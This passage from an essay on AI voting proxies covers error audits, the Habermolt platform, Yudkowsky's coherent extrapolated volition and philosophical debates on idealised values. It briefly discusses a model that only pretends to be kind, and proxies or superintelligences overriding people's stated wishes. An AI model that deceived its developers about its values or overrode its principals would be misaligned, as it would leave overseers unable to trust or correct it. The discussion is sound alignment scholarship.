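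A proxy that asks too often saves the person it represents little time. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested whether agents could learn how simulated users wanted to be helped, using feedback from 99 sessions over four months. Three of the four memory systems did no better than an agent with no memory. The fourth improved accuracy, but it also applied users' preferences to situations they didn't fit.

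### How many votes to check

Checking every vote would take nearly as long as voting, so most residents would check a sample. If a proxy gets a share *e* of its votes wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find no errors is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If 10% of the votes are wrong, a resident needs 29 checks to have at least a 95% chance of finding an error.

Now suppose the proxy gets half of novel cases wrong and all other cases right. If novel cases are 5% of its votes, then 2.5% of its votes are wrong.

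| Votes the resident checks | Share of them that are wrong | Checks needed for 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random votes, errors spread evenly | 10% | 29 |
| Random votes, errors only in novel cases | 2.5% | 119 |
| Novel cases only | 50% | 5 |
| Cases flagged as novel, half of them correctly | 25% | 11 |

A resident with 30 measures a year would need about four years to collect 119 votes, and only about six of those would be novel. Checking only the novel votes wouldn't find an error much sooner, because it would take more than three years for five of them to come up, but the resident would have five votes to check instead of 119.

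But somebody has to recognise which cases are novel. A few false alarms are tolerable, as the last row shows, but missed cases are a bigger problem. Suppose the proxy flags a measure when its concepts give conflicting answers, but not when it confidently applies an old concept that no longer fits. The errors might then all be in unflagged votes, and the resident would miss them by checking only the flagged ones. It would be safer to check a random sample of the unflagged votes too. The resident could also set rules that don't depend on the proxy's judgement, such as always checking the first vote on a new kind of project.

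If 29 random checks find no errors, the resident can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 10%, but can't conclude that it is zero.

People's own inconsistency also limits how closely any proxy can match their answers, a limit called the test-retest ceiling. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, participants departed from their usual answer an average of 6% to 20% of the time, so even a proxy that always gave the usual answer would disagree with them just as often.

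In an audit, a resident's inconsistency can look like a proxy's error. If a resident departs from their usual answer 10% of the time, 29 checks have a 95% chance of producing at least one disagreement even with a perfect proxy. A perfectly consistent resident and a proxy that is wrong 10% of the time would produce the same result. The resident should therefore answer again on another day before a disagreement counts as an error. If their departures are independent, they would contradict a perfect proxy both times only 1% of the time. Residents are probably less consistent on novel measures, since Keswani and colleagues' participants were less consistent on difficult choices.

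Past votes can also help decide when a proxy should abstain. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that tests a model on questions with known answers and works out how confident it must be for its error rate to stay below a chosen limit. The model doesn't answer when its confidence is below that threshold. Even a proxy that made no mistakes would need 59 past votes above the threshold to show with 95% confidence that its error rate was below 5%. The result would apply only to future votes that resemble the past ones.

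### What happened on Habermolt

Habermolt, the public platform where agents deliberate on people's behalf, has tried to let users correct their agents. When Low and colleagues described it in May 2026, it had 159 agents and had held 140 deliberations.

An agent first interviews its user in an informal chat and decides what to save in its *memory*, a text document it uses in every deliberation. The interview can influence the views it is supposed to record. Low and Duys give the example of a parent who leans towards banning social media for under-15s when asked about children's mental health, but leans against a ban when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

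The agent looks through the open deliberations on a schedule the user chooses and joins those where it judges its memory sufficient. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences without consulting the user. It can also propose a statement for the whole group, and it ranks all the statements agents have proposed. The Schulze method, a voting rule, picks the winner from these rankings. When an agent adds a statement later, the platform puts it in the middle of each existing ranking until the other agents update theirs. Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions and rankings at any time, and the platform then recalculates the winner.

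To see whether opinions reflected individual users, Low and colleagues measured how similar each opinion was to others in the same deliberation, with 1 as the closest possible match. Opinions that agents wrote without the user had a mean similarity of 0.745. Those written after an interview about the topic averaged 0.649, but there were only 33 of them. Opinions from agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models, averaged 0.747, so the uniformity doesn't seem to come from one particular model.

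Agents with longer memories wrote slightly more typical opinions. The correlation between the length of an agent's memory and its opinion's similarity to the others was 0.15.

Similarity between opinions is only an indirect sign that a proxy misrepresents its users. Users may really have agreed with each other, and those who took the time for an interview may already have had more unusual views. Very different opinions could also all be inaccurate. A more direct test would show each user two unlabeled opinions, one written from memory and one written after an interview, and ask which was closer to their view.

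Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by Habermolt, only 8 had ever revised one. Low and Duys think people don't bother to check an agent when the result of the deliberation won't change anything, so the other 83 weren't necessarily satisfied.

The platform tried to bring users back with a weekly email. A language model compared the agent's recent actions with its memory and highlighted the action most likely to misrepresent the user. This can find an opinion that contradicts the memory, but it will miss one that repeats a mistake in the memory.

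Users explained only a few of their corrections. Some thought the agent had put their view too strongly and, for example, changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others wanted to add a second position to the one the agent had chosen. The agents' instructions probably contributed to both problems, because they banned hedging and presenting both sides. They allowed an agent to write that it had no clear position, but that doesn't help a user who has a qualified one.

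Asking the agent for a rewrite didn't always work either. One user objected that central planning in the USSR had failed. The agent conceded this in its rewrite but still argued for a world government, and the user gave up.

### Correcting a mistake or recording a change of mind

A user may edit an opinion because their agent got it wrong or because they changed their mind, and Habermolt can't distinguish the two. For example, a resident might change "supports new industry" in the proxy's notes to "opposes new industry near the river".

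If the proxy misread the resident, it should remove the old entry and reconsider everything it inferred from that entry. Keeping the entry as a former view would falsely suggest that the resident is turning against industry, and the proxy might then expect that shift to continue.

If the resident changed their mind, the old entry was right and should stay in the notes with an end date. Deleting it as a mistake would discard evidence that the proxy had understood the resident.

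Low and colleagues suggest asking users, when they make an edit, whether they are correcting the proxy's mistake or have changed their mind. That is easy to do, but people may misremember what they used to think. Dated answers to a fixed list of questions would help. If the resident already opposed building near the river when they first answered the list, the proxy probably misread them.

On Habermolt, correcting the agent's memory also changes only what it writes in future. The user has to find and fix any earlier opinions that contain the same mistake, and there may be more of these the longer the agent has been active. The memory is a single block of text, so the platform has no record of which part of it led to which opinion.

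Low and colleagues propose dividing the memory into separate entries and linking each one to the contributions it influenced. If the resident deleted "supports new industry", the platform could list every opinion that relied on it. On Habermolt, the resident could correct those opinions and the platform would recalculate the results. A town can't rerun an election in the same way, so a proxy that casts binding votes would need to show the resident, before the vote, which entries it is relying on.

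## Coherent extrapolated volition and how a personal proxy differs from it

Most checks on a proxy depend on the resident knowing how they wanted to vote. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) thinks nobody is wise enough to choose directly what goal to give a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any human. If its programmers wrote in their own moral principles, they could make their mistakes permanent. He points out that not long ago Black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus, and suspects that later generations will find some of today's normal practices just as shocking. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI would instead work out what people would want if they understood more, and act where those wishes agree.

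### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, but his *volition* is to take box B, because he wants the diamond. Someone who knows where the diamond is and gives him box A follows his instructions without helping him.

A helper who knows Fred's volition still has to decide how to act on it. The helper could open both boxes, advise him to switch, hand him B, secretly move the diamond into A, or let him choose badly so he takes more care next time. A proxy has similar options when the resident opposes the data centre because of a false belief about chemicals.

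To extrapolate Fred's volition, we imagine a Fred who knows where the diamond is and ask what he would choose. This is so easy that people rarely notice doing it. But suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and the question is how to program a safe one. He would need years of education to answer, and he might write quite different programs depending on how those years went. Today's Fred might not recognise the person who wrote them. Still, some of his present wishes apply. Even if he doesn't know what a paperclip is, he wouldn't want anyone to build an AI that covered the solar system in paperclips.

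Yudkowsky calls the process that works out someone's volition a *dynamic*. He doesn't explain how to build one, and he warns that labelling a program's output someone's volition doesn't guarantee that it is. For example, a program could simulate replacing Fred with a potted plant, interpret the movement of its leaves, and label the result Fred's volition.

### What the definition asks for

The definition starts by imagining four changes in people. If they *knew more*, they would no longer want things based on factual mistakes, as Fred would stop asking for box A. *Thought faster* also covers thinking better. Someone might plan to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought prefer a simple method with three ropes and a teddy bear.

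The condition that we *were more the people we wished we were* requires more than information and intelligence. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve because he hates him, but says it is because Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. To reach that conclusion, the AI has to look inside Fred's mind and distinguish his motive from his excuse. A personal proxy has only Fred's choices and what he says about them, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no one can separate a person's values from their mistakes using choices alone.

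*Had grown up farther together* means that the AI should model people together rather than predict who each person would become by making all their decisions alone, because people's values develop through contact with others. If each proxy in a town extrapolated its own resident separately, it would leave out how the residents would influence one another.

The AI should act only where the extrapolation *converges rather than diverges*, and should leave options open where humanity's future depends on decisions people haven't made yet. People's wishes must also *cohere rather than interfere*. In Yudkowsky's example, the hatreds of two hostile groups cancel out, while the wishes of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, add up.

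The last two clauses apply our wishes to the process itself. *Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated* means that Fred's volition includes only the desires he would want it to include. *Interpreted as we wish that interpreted* allows the process to rewrite or replace itself. Yudkowsky therefore calls CEV an "initial dynamic", a way of asking humanity what it wants an AI to do, and the answer might be a different procedure or no such AI.

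### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, though he calls them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

*Spread* is unpredictability in a person's volition. If someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can calculate, their volition about the banana is spread out. A resident who votes no after twelve of twenty simulated hearings and yes after the other eight also has a lot of spread.

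*Muddle* is self-contradiction in what a person wants. Someone is muddled about a banana if they would dislike having it but complain if they didn't get it. A resident voting on a data centre might similarly resent it if the town built it and resent the lost jobs if it didn't. Predicting the resident's reactions more accurately wouldn't help a proxy choose how to vote, because it would only make the proxy more certain that the resident would regret either vote.

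*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once it was explained. At a medium distance, they would need a long education and a lot of argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. At a long distance, they would find the result incomprehensible, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from merely annoying or outrageous.

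An extrapolation can have little spread but great distance. For example, a very capable AI might be nearly certain that people's distant future selves would value something, even though nobody alive could understand why.

### Why objections count for more than requests

*Coherence* is strong agreement among many people's volitions, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. It differs from majority rule because a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky also wants coherence to be easier to block than to create, so the AI should be cautious about acting on a yes and "listen carefully for 'no'".

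Yudkowsky's reason is that preventing one specific outcome usually interferes with the future less than bringing one about. If a town has ten possible uses for its riverbank, ruling out a data centre leaves nine, but requiring one leaves only the data centre. If the extrapolation is wrong, the town loses one good option in the first case and possibly nine in the second. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes.

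To apply Yudkowsky's reasoning to a ballot, a voting proxy would have to consider which possibilities each result closes off. It can't treat no as the safe answer, because a no vote on a flood barrier could leave the town under water, and a yes vote on a temporary ban could keep every option open.

When spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the question pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way instead of guessing. Yudkowsky would accept the conclusion that humanity doesn't want anything coherent. He would let the programmers try up to about three reasonable definitions of "want", because people who search through many definitions can pick the one whose answer they like. A proxy's equivalent of calling a programmer is returning the vote to the resident.

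Within two days of writing these rules about coherence, Yudkowsky decided that they described a pleasant world to live in but didn't necessarily belong in the initial dynamic, where requiring broad agreement could prevent people from replacing a flawed design. He left both versions in the paper to show that he was still working on the problem.

### When Yudkowsky thinks CEV should be attempted

Yudkowsky later restated the proposal in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. There he recommends CEV only to people who are extremely confident that they can give an AI a very complicated goal, which rules it out for the first powerful AI a project builds. He says the first should probably be a "Task AGI", which has general abilities but does limited jobs and has no open-ended mission of its own. Its job would be to get humanity out of immediate danger. Rival groups could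 agree in advance to attempt CEV after that.

CEV is too hard for a first attempt partly because even phrases like "know more" are complicated and involve value judgements. Before telling an AI to carry out CEV, developers would probably need it to have learned what people mean by their instructions. Yudkowsky thinks that if AI with general human abilities is 20 years away or less, it is wiser to plan for the limited kind of AI.

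Agreeing on CEV beforehand is attractive because people can accept the same question while expecting different answers. He compares this to two scientists who disagree by a factor of a million about the mass of an electron. Neither would let the other program their own figure into an AI, and both would dislike a compromise figure, but they could agree to let the AI work out the mass from the evidence.

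Yudkowsky also writes on Arbital that if people's volitions differ on pizza toppings but all include not being killed by an AI, the AI should protect people and leave the toppings alone. If their volitions seem to have nothing in common, not even the wish not to be killed, he thinks somebody has probably chosen a silly definition of volition.

A note Yudkowsky added in 2023 is more pessimistic. Thomas Cederborg had found a flaw in one way of combining volitions, in which people negotiate over the future and a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if the talks fail. Suppose 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For everyone else, failed talks are then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing, so they would be willing to give the 1% the entire future in return for a promise not to harm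 them. Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who might overlook this, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to implement CEV reliably. He adds that CEV probably wasn't a good idea for unenhanced humans to attempt anyway, however long they deliberated.

### One resident's vote or everyone's future

A personal proxy doesn't have to find anything that people agree on. If Ruth wants to charge companies for river water and Lena doesn't, their proxies can vote differently and the town's voting rules decide the result. CEV has to combine people's volitions itself, so it depends on humanity having something to agree on. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea of a hidden common goal as not very useful.

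Yudkowsky considers a superintelligence that gives each person their own wish, which would resemble a town of proxies. He objects that the programmers would have to decide how individuals may affect each other, and no individual's volition could later change those rules. A collective process could choose to hand power to individuals, but individuals acting separately couldn't create one. Towns don't have this problem with proxies, since residents can still change the voting rules by ordinary political means.

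A mistake in a superintelligence's goal might never be reversible, while a proxy's wrong vote usually doesn't change the result, and a town can sometimes vote again. But CEV would leave many everyday decisions alone. Yudkowsky imagined it choosing a few background rules that people could learn and understand, or giving humanity emergency first aid, without managing the details of anyone's life. He would probably want a town's residents to decide for themselves whether to have a data centre. CEV could also wait when the answer was unclear, while a proxy has to vote or abstain by election day.

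The third difference is whether the people affected can correct the system. Yudkowsky would let programmers stop a CEV before they set it irrevocably in motion, but not adjust what it does: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He suggests that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If the programmers could keep changing the outcome until they liked it, they would in effect have taken over the world.

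Previewing the future that a CEV would produce is itself risky. On Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines ancient Greeks who build a CEV, see that the future it predicts contains no glorious deaths in battle, and override it. But if they virtuously refuse to look, they may miss a fault that destroys them. He proposes letting the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors approve or reject everyone's CEV. If it rejected the CEV, the AI would try again without the parts of people's volitions that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. If it rejected that version too, the AI would shut down.

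In all these versions, most living people influence the outcome only through the AI's model of them. If that model is wrong about someone, they have no vote or opinion to revise. A resident with a proxy can edit its ballot line by line, which isn't a takeover because the vote is their own. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* makes a similar case for much more powerful systems. It proposes to keep asking the AI how it would interpret various commands as it becomes more capable, and to retrain it if the answers are bad.

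Finally, a delegate needs only the resident's stated preference, while CEV aims at extrapolated volition. CEV still gives some weight to people's present decisions, and Yudkowsky expects it to turn gradually into direct voting as people become wise enough that their decisions match their volitions. A proxy can also aim for something in between, such as predicting what the resident would say after one correction or one weekend of hearings. That is already extrapolation, and somebody has to decide how far the proxy may go.

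### How far a proxy should extrapolate

Yudkowsky argues that in ordinary life, a helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree. He writes that people are too bad at extrapolating, and that their evolved tendency to interfere in others' lives "for their own good" is too strong. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following someone's volition while that person protests.

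Yudkowsky doesn't apply this rule to superintelligence. If a genie warns Fred that his wish is dangerous and Fred angrily orders it to stop arguing, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting the wish and shooting Fred. He writes that "Genies ain't human, humans ain't genies," so different precautions apply.

A voting proxy is an AI, but its situation is much more like the friend's. It isn't good at extrapolating individual views either, and although it has no evolved urge to interfere, the pull of the model default can have the same effect. If a resident insists on an unwise vote about a data centre, the result won't be fatal, so the proxy can give its warning and then vote as instructed.

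The rule also keeps the proxy within the range where somebody can check it.

| Distance | What a proxy might claim | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | "You would vote yes if you knew that the site won't release chemicals." | Tell the resident and ask |
| Medium | "You would vote no after a year of studying the river." | Educate the resident, then ask |
| Long | "You would vote yes for reasons you can't yet understand." | No available check |

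The proxy can easily ask the resident, but it should state the fact without adding its own conclusion, because the resident may defer to the proxy. Some participants in the ACPAgent workshops may have done so.

Checking a medium-distance claim can take months, and the proxy saves no time if the resident has to study every question for a year. But a town could educate a small random group of residents, as researchers do in deliberative polls, and compare their conclusions with what their proxies predicted. The comparison would hold only for that course of education, since a different one might have led the same people to different conclusions.

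When a proxy extrapolates far ahead, today's resident can't judge its claim about what they would want, and the future resident who could doesn't exist. Waiting wouldn't solve this, because the resident would grow into only one of the people they might have become. *Position* (2026), a paper on what goals to give AI, notes that nobody can check CEV's output today, but people can check some of what it relies on, such as whether the AI is accurate and competent. Likewise, a hydrologist can check whether a proxy is right about the water level in August, even if nobody can confirm what thirty years beside the river would lead the resident to want.

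### What happens when a town adds up its proxies

Yudkowsky thought that a whole population might be easier to extrapolate than one person. An AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree with a proposal without being able to say which individuals would. He speculated that crude guesses about individuals, based on very little information, might be enough to get some aspects of the extrapolation right. This is statistically sound as long as the errors in those guesses are independent.

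Suppose 1,000 residents each have a proxy that estimates their support for the data centre from 0 to 100. The estimates are too high for some people and too low for others, and the errors have a standard deviation of 20 points. If the errors are independent, the average of *n* estimates has a typical error of 20/√*n*, or about 0.6 points for 1,000 people. Now suppose the model also moves every estimate 8 points towards its default.

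| Number of proxies | Typical error from independent mistakes | Error from the shared shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 8 |
| 100 | 2 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 8 |

The shared shift is easy to overlook in any one resident, where it is smaller than the usual error. But it makes up almost all of the error for the town, and adding more residents doesn't reduce it.

The shift can also reverse a vote. Suppose residents' real support follows a bell curve with an average of 46 and a standard deviation of 25, and anyone above 50 votes yes. About 44% would vote yes, so the measure fails. With only the independent errors, about 45% of the proxies would vote yes, and it would still fail. Adding the 8-point shift raises that to 55%, and the measure passes.

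Even a weak correlation between the proxies' errors can make their average much less accurate. If the errors of any two proxies had a correlation of just 0.05, the average of 1,000 would typically be off by 4.5 points, compared with 0.6 if the errors were independent. The town would learn no more from its 1,000 proxies than from about 20 independent ones. Proxies built on one model probably have correlated errors, since they have the same training and respond to the same wording.

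A town can measure a shared shift in its proxies by asking a random sample of residents. With 100 people, the average gap between proxy and person would have a typical error of 2 points, so a shift of 8 would be clear. The town could subtract the shift from the total, although this wouldn't reveal which individual proxies were wrong. The method works only for preferences that people can report. To measure the same shift in medium-distance extrapolations, the town would have to educate the 100 people first, and at a long distance it would have nobody to ask.

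Shared errors are more dangerous for CEV than for an average, because CEV relies on agreement. If one model extrapolated everyone's volition and shifted every result towards its own default, people's wishes would appear to cohere, and the AI might act with great confidence on an agreement that the model had created. Yudkowsky worried about a related risk. He thought the AI might have to avoid simulating people in enough detail to make the simulations conscious, and that this could systematically bias its extrapolations.

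### One person who thinks for centuries

Indirect normativity means specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of stating them directly (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*). CEV is one example. Another is the proposal in Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), which extrapolates a single person and tries to define the AI's goal precisely enough to write as mathematics.

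The proposal has three parts. H is a mathematical description of a real person's brain, and T is an imaginary computer with unlimited computing power. The simulated person can use T to build a comfortable place to live, create colleagues and think for as long as they need. Their eventual decision determines U, the *utility function*, which scores each outcome the AI might bring about.

The AI only has to reason about what the simulation would probably produce, so nobody has to run it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares this to defining *n* as the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰. The definition specifies exactly one number, even though counting the primes would be infeasible. Similarly, an AI that couldn't calculate U might still infer that the simulated person would condemn torture, and so avoid it.

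In the discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano's summary of the idea for a web forum, a commenter doubts that the AI could always make such inferences. If the brain data in the definition were scrambled so that only an enormous search could unscramble it, the definition would still specify the same U. People would still be confident that U condemned torture, but the AI couldn't work that out from the definition. The reply is that the AI could learn from the people around it, who already predict each other fairly well. If so, the AI would in practice depend on what people say and do, which is much the same evidence a personal proxy uses.

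Christiano claims only that his proposal was the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He doesn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he thinks a precise proposal is useful because people can make precise objections to it.

Several commenters objected that the simulated person might not stay the same person. The simulated person would have to design their whole environment at the start, and those choices could affect everything that followed. They might become resentful, or spend centuries entertaining themselves. Christiano adds that they would soon realise their situation was hypothetical, which might change their views about how much hypothetical people matter.

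*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds the objection that each technical choice in the simulation is also a choice about values. Its author is less charitable when hungry, which seems a good reason to leave hunger out of the model, but knowing what hunger feels like is part of what makes people care about those who suffer from it. The programmers would have to decide whether to include it, whose brain to use, and how long to let it think. The author prefers CEV, which at least takes everyone's values into account.

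A developer who simulates a weekend of hearings for the resident has to make similar choices about which witnesses speak and when the hearings end. But the resident can look at the result and reject it. In Christiano's proposal, the real person whose brain H describes cannot reject what their simulated self decides.

### Would a language model reflect as the person would?

Neither CEV nor Christiano's proposal includes a method for building an AI that extrapolates correctly. In *Alignment*, Trott suggests simply telling a very good language model to do what a chosen person would have wanted after thinking about it carefully for a while. The instruction would refer to the person as they were before superintelligence existed, so the AI couldn't satisfy it by manipulating them. Trott argues that a more capable model would understand the instruction better and so follow its intended meaning more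 closely. As someone pointed out in a reply, this is CEV for a single person.

Another reply objects that a model trained only to predict text predicts what would probably follow the instruction on the internet, not what the person would want. The commenter contrasts this with a detailed physical simulation of someone picking an apple, which would show a person fetching a ladder or climbing the tree. Given the title "Notes From a Prompt Factory", a text predictor will correctly predict a piece of fiction, because no real prompt factory has published its notes. Nobody has published what a particular resident concluded after centuries of reflection either, so a perfect text predictor would produce the kind of thing people make up about such conclusions.

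This objection applies less directly to current chatbots, because developers train them to do more than continue internet text. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) raises a problem that remains after such training. Suppose a model behaves much as a kind person would, and its developers then make it far more capable by rewarding it for solving programming and mathematics problems. People's values instead change as they learn new facts, have new experiences and try to make their goals consistent. The model and the person might agree today but end up with different goals, because different processes changed them.

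The post also describes a kind of growth its author would trust more. Suppose people took a drug that made them more intelligent, compared their new thoughts with their old diaries, and asked friends whether their values had changed. They could then stop taking the drug and see whether they still agreed with their conclusions. Their ordinary selves could therefore partly check a claim about a distant self.

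One commenter replies that humans have no example of a kind superintelligence to copy either, so any method of making people much more intelligent could also damage their values. The commenter argues that comparing AI training with an ideal, unspecified way of growing up makes the AI look worse than it should. Another commenter expects the motives that developers reinforce in a model to persist as it becomes more capable, and sees the main danger as a model that was only pretending to be kind from the start.

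Nobody can test these arguments on a superintelligence, but simulated deliberation is a small version of the same problem. The reruns of the Korean nuclear poll suggest that those models did not reproduce how people's views changed, even with a little reflection, although their agents knew very little about the people they represented.

A commenter on Trott's post suggests that a moderate extrapolation could be reliable even if unlimited reflection has no single end point. Different ways of extrapolating might agree fairly well up to about the point where a person is twice as intelligent and has ten times as much time to think and ten times as much information, then diverge with further thinking. If so, an AI should stop extrapolating while they still agree. For a proxy, developers could look for that point by simulating longer and longer hearings in several ways and noting when the predicted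 votes began to differ. But agreement between simulations from one model could come from the model default, so the developers would also need some real residents to sit through the hearings.

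## Whether a person's extrapolated values are still their own

Suppose several methods of simulating how the resident would reflect further all end in a vote against the data centre. The resident has done none of this reflecting and wants to vote for it. Even if the simulations are accurate, the resident can ask why the wishes of a person they have not become should decide their vote today.

### The argument for extrapolation

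The usual argument has three steps:

1. People have false beliefs, and some of their choices depend on them.
2. They would disown those choices if they learned the truth.
3. So serving a person means acting on what they would want without the errors.

Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) gives an example much like Fred and the wrong box. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot that feels nothing. If he knew this, he would stop caring about it in this way.

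The third step goes further than this example supports. Correcting Alfred's belief doesn't change his aim, because he already wanted a happy puppy. In most of Carlsmith's other cases, nobody is wrong about the facts. Denny knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity would probably save several lives, but he is inclined to buy a grand piano. He would donate if he imagined those lives more vividly. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. To treat Denny's or Harriet's desire as an error, someone has to decide that imagining the options vividly is better than considering them coolly, or that Harriet's wish about her desires should count for more than the desires themselves. Carlsmith suspects that much of extrapolation's appeal comes from cases like Alfred's, where it only helps people get what they already want.

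### What a fully informed self would want

Philosophers have developed the argument into *full-information theories* of what is good for a person. According to Dorsey, on these theories a person's good depends on what they would desire with, for example, full information or full experience, not on what they desire now.

In 1979, Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. The therapist is not supposed to praise or scold, so that only the facts influence the desire. If the resident's dislike of data centres would fade after enough of this, it is not rational in Brandt's sense.

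Peter Railton added a second step in 1986. His example is Lonnie, a dehydrated traveller who feels ill and craves milk, which would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie isn't thirsty for anything in particular, so what he wants for himself doesn't show what the actual Lonnie should drink. But he would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Lonnie's good is therefore what his informed self would want him to want.

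In the 1990s, Michael Smith used a similar idea to explain what people have reason to do. He discusses a squash player who has just lost badly. If the player were perfectly rational, he would walk over and shake the winner's hand. But he is so angry that he would hit the winner with his racket if he got close, so his rational self would advise him to leave the court. The ideal self serves as an adviser here, because copying what it would do is dangerous. A proxy also has to choose between doing what a person's ideal self would do and doing what that self would advise. For example, a fully informed resident might cast a complicated vote to send the council a message, but advise the actual resident, who won't follow what the council does next, to vote simply.

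Smith also expected fully rational people to end up with the same desires about what to do in a given situation. Brandt's and Railton's theories did not need this agreement, but CEV needs something close to it. Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of such theories have overlooked how different the roles of idealisation can be. An objection to treating people's informed selves as the final authority on their values may be a weak objection to using those selves as advisers.

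### Whether one person can know every life

An informed self would need to know what each possible life is like from the inside to say which would be best for someone. David Sobel pointed out in 1994 that the experience of some lives depends on not knowing the others. One of his examples is an Amish person who has never known any other way of living. An informed self who remembers living in many other ways can't experience that life as the Amish person does.

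The adviser might live the lives one at a time, forgetting each before starting the next, and get all the memories back at the end. Sobel doubted that anyone could then compare the lives fairly. He also feared that such an adviser would see an ordinary human life much as we would see life after severe brain damage, and might conclude that the ordinary life wasn't worth living.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that what people take from an experience depends on their character. A resident who hates crowds could appreciate a life among them only by acquiring a different temperament. After enough such changes, the extrapolated resident giving the advice may no longer be the same person in any sense that matters.

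One reply is to replace the single adviser with many versions of the resident, who could each live one life and then argue and vote. But somebody has to choose their voting rules, and Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting procedures to settle it by a vote under the best procedure. A more modest reply is that few decisions require comparing every possible life. To vote on the data centre, the resident needs to know about the August water level and the school budget, but not what it is like to be a monk. This seems right for most ballots. It works less well if the proxy predicts what the resident would want after thirty years beside the river, because that does require comparing whole lives.

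### Being informed in different ways

David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that a person can have the same facts in mind in different ways, and that the way can affect how the facts move them. The data centre scored 4 for jobs and −3 for the river, so the resident votes no if the river's weight is above 4/3. Suppose the resident reads a table of water levels and the weight stays at 1.2. The total is 4 − 3.6 = +0.4, and the resident votes yes. A film of the same river at the same levels might raise the weight to 1.5, making the total 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, and the resident would then vote no.

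Brandt asked for vividness, which seems to favour the film, but a film about families leaving a town without work could be just as vivid and might push the resident back towards yes. Showing the resident everything doesn't fully solve this, because the order of the films may matter.

The best reply to Velleman's objection is probably to check whether the resident's vote changes with the presentation, rather than look for the one correct presentation. If the resident would vote no whether they last saw the table, the river film or the film about jobs, the objection makes no practical difference. If the vote depends on which they saw last, full information doesn't settle it, and the proxy should return the decision to the resident.

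### Why the informed self should decide

Don Loeb asked in 1995 why a person should care what their fully informed self would want, even if there were only one way to be fully informed. Information changes people in some ways that seem to have nothing to do with their good. For example, a patient who watched every second of an operation on film might refuse surgery they badly need.

Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version prefers a universe full of tiny flowing mirrors to a world of happy puppies, and insists that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculous mistake. The mirrors compute something he can't explain to the present Carlsmith. It may be slightly like happiness, but it probably isn't conscious. The enormous Carlsmith may have seen something precious that his earlier self can't grasp, or he may have become an alien who happens to have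 started out as Carlsmith.

A smaller case with the same structure is a novel that contains no false statements but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist would call it brainwashing before reading it, and afterwards would say that it had opened their eyes. If the question were factual, one could check which judgment was right. But on a full-information theory, the reader's values *are* whatever the right process produces, so there is nothing further to check.

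Rosati later offered what may be the best answer to Loeb. She suggested that an idealised self has authority only if the person would care about its reactions when they are calm, awake and thinking normally. The resident would presumably care what they would think if they knew how much water the data centre used, but might not care what they would think if they were vastly more intelligent. This condition ties the idealisation to the actual person but rules out the more ambitious kinds of idealisation.

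Another answer is that a fully informed self already knows everything they could learn from the world, so there is no reason to wait for a wiser one. Carlsmith finds this appealing but points out that it doesn't resolve conflicts between values. If the resident can't decide from what they know today how much a river is worth compared with a job, knowing everything may not help them decide.

### Choosing how to idealise

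Somebody therefore has to choose among the possible idealisations, and Carlsmith finds difficulties with each basis for the choice.

One basis would be a standard that applies to everyone, whatever they value. Full information is the most plausible such standard, but it leaves too much undecided. Adding requirements such as empathy or freedom from bias introduces value judgements that the facts alone don't justify.

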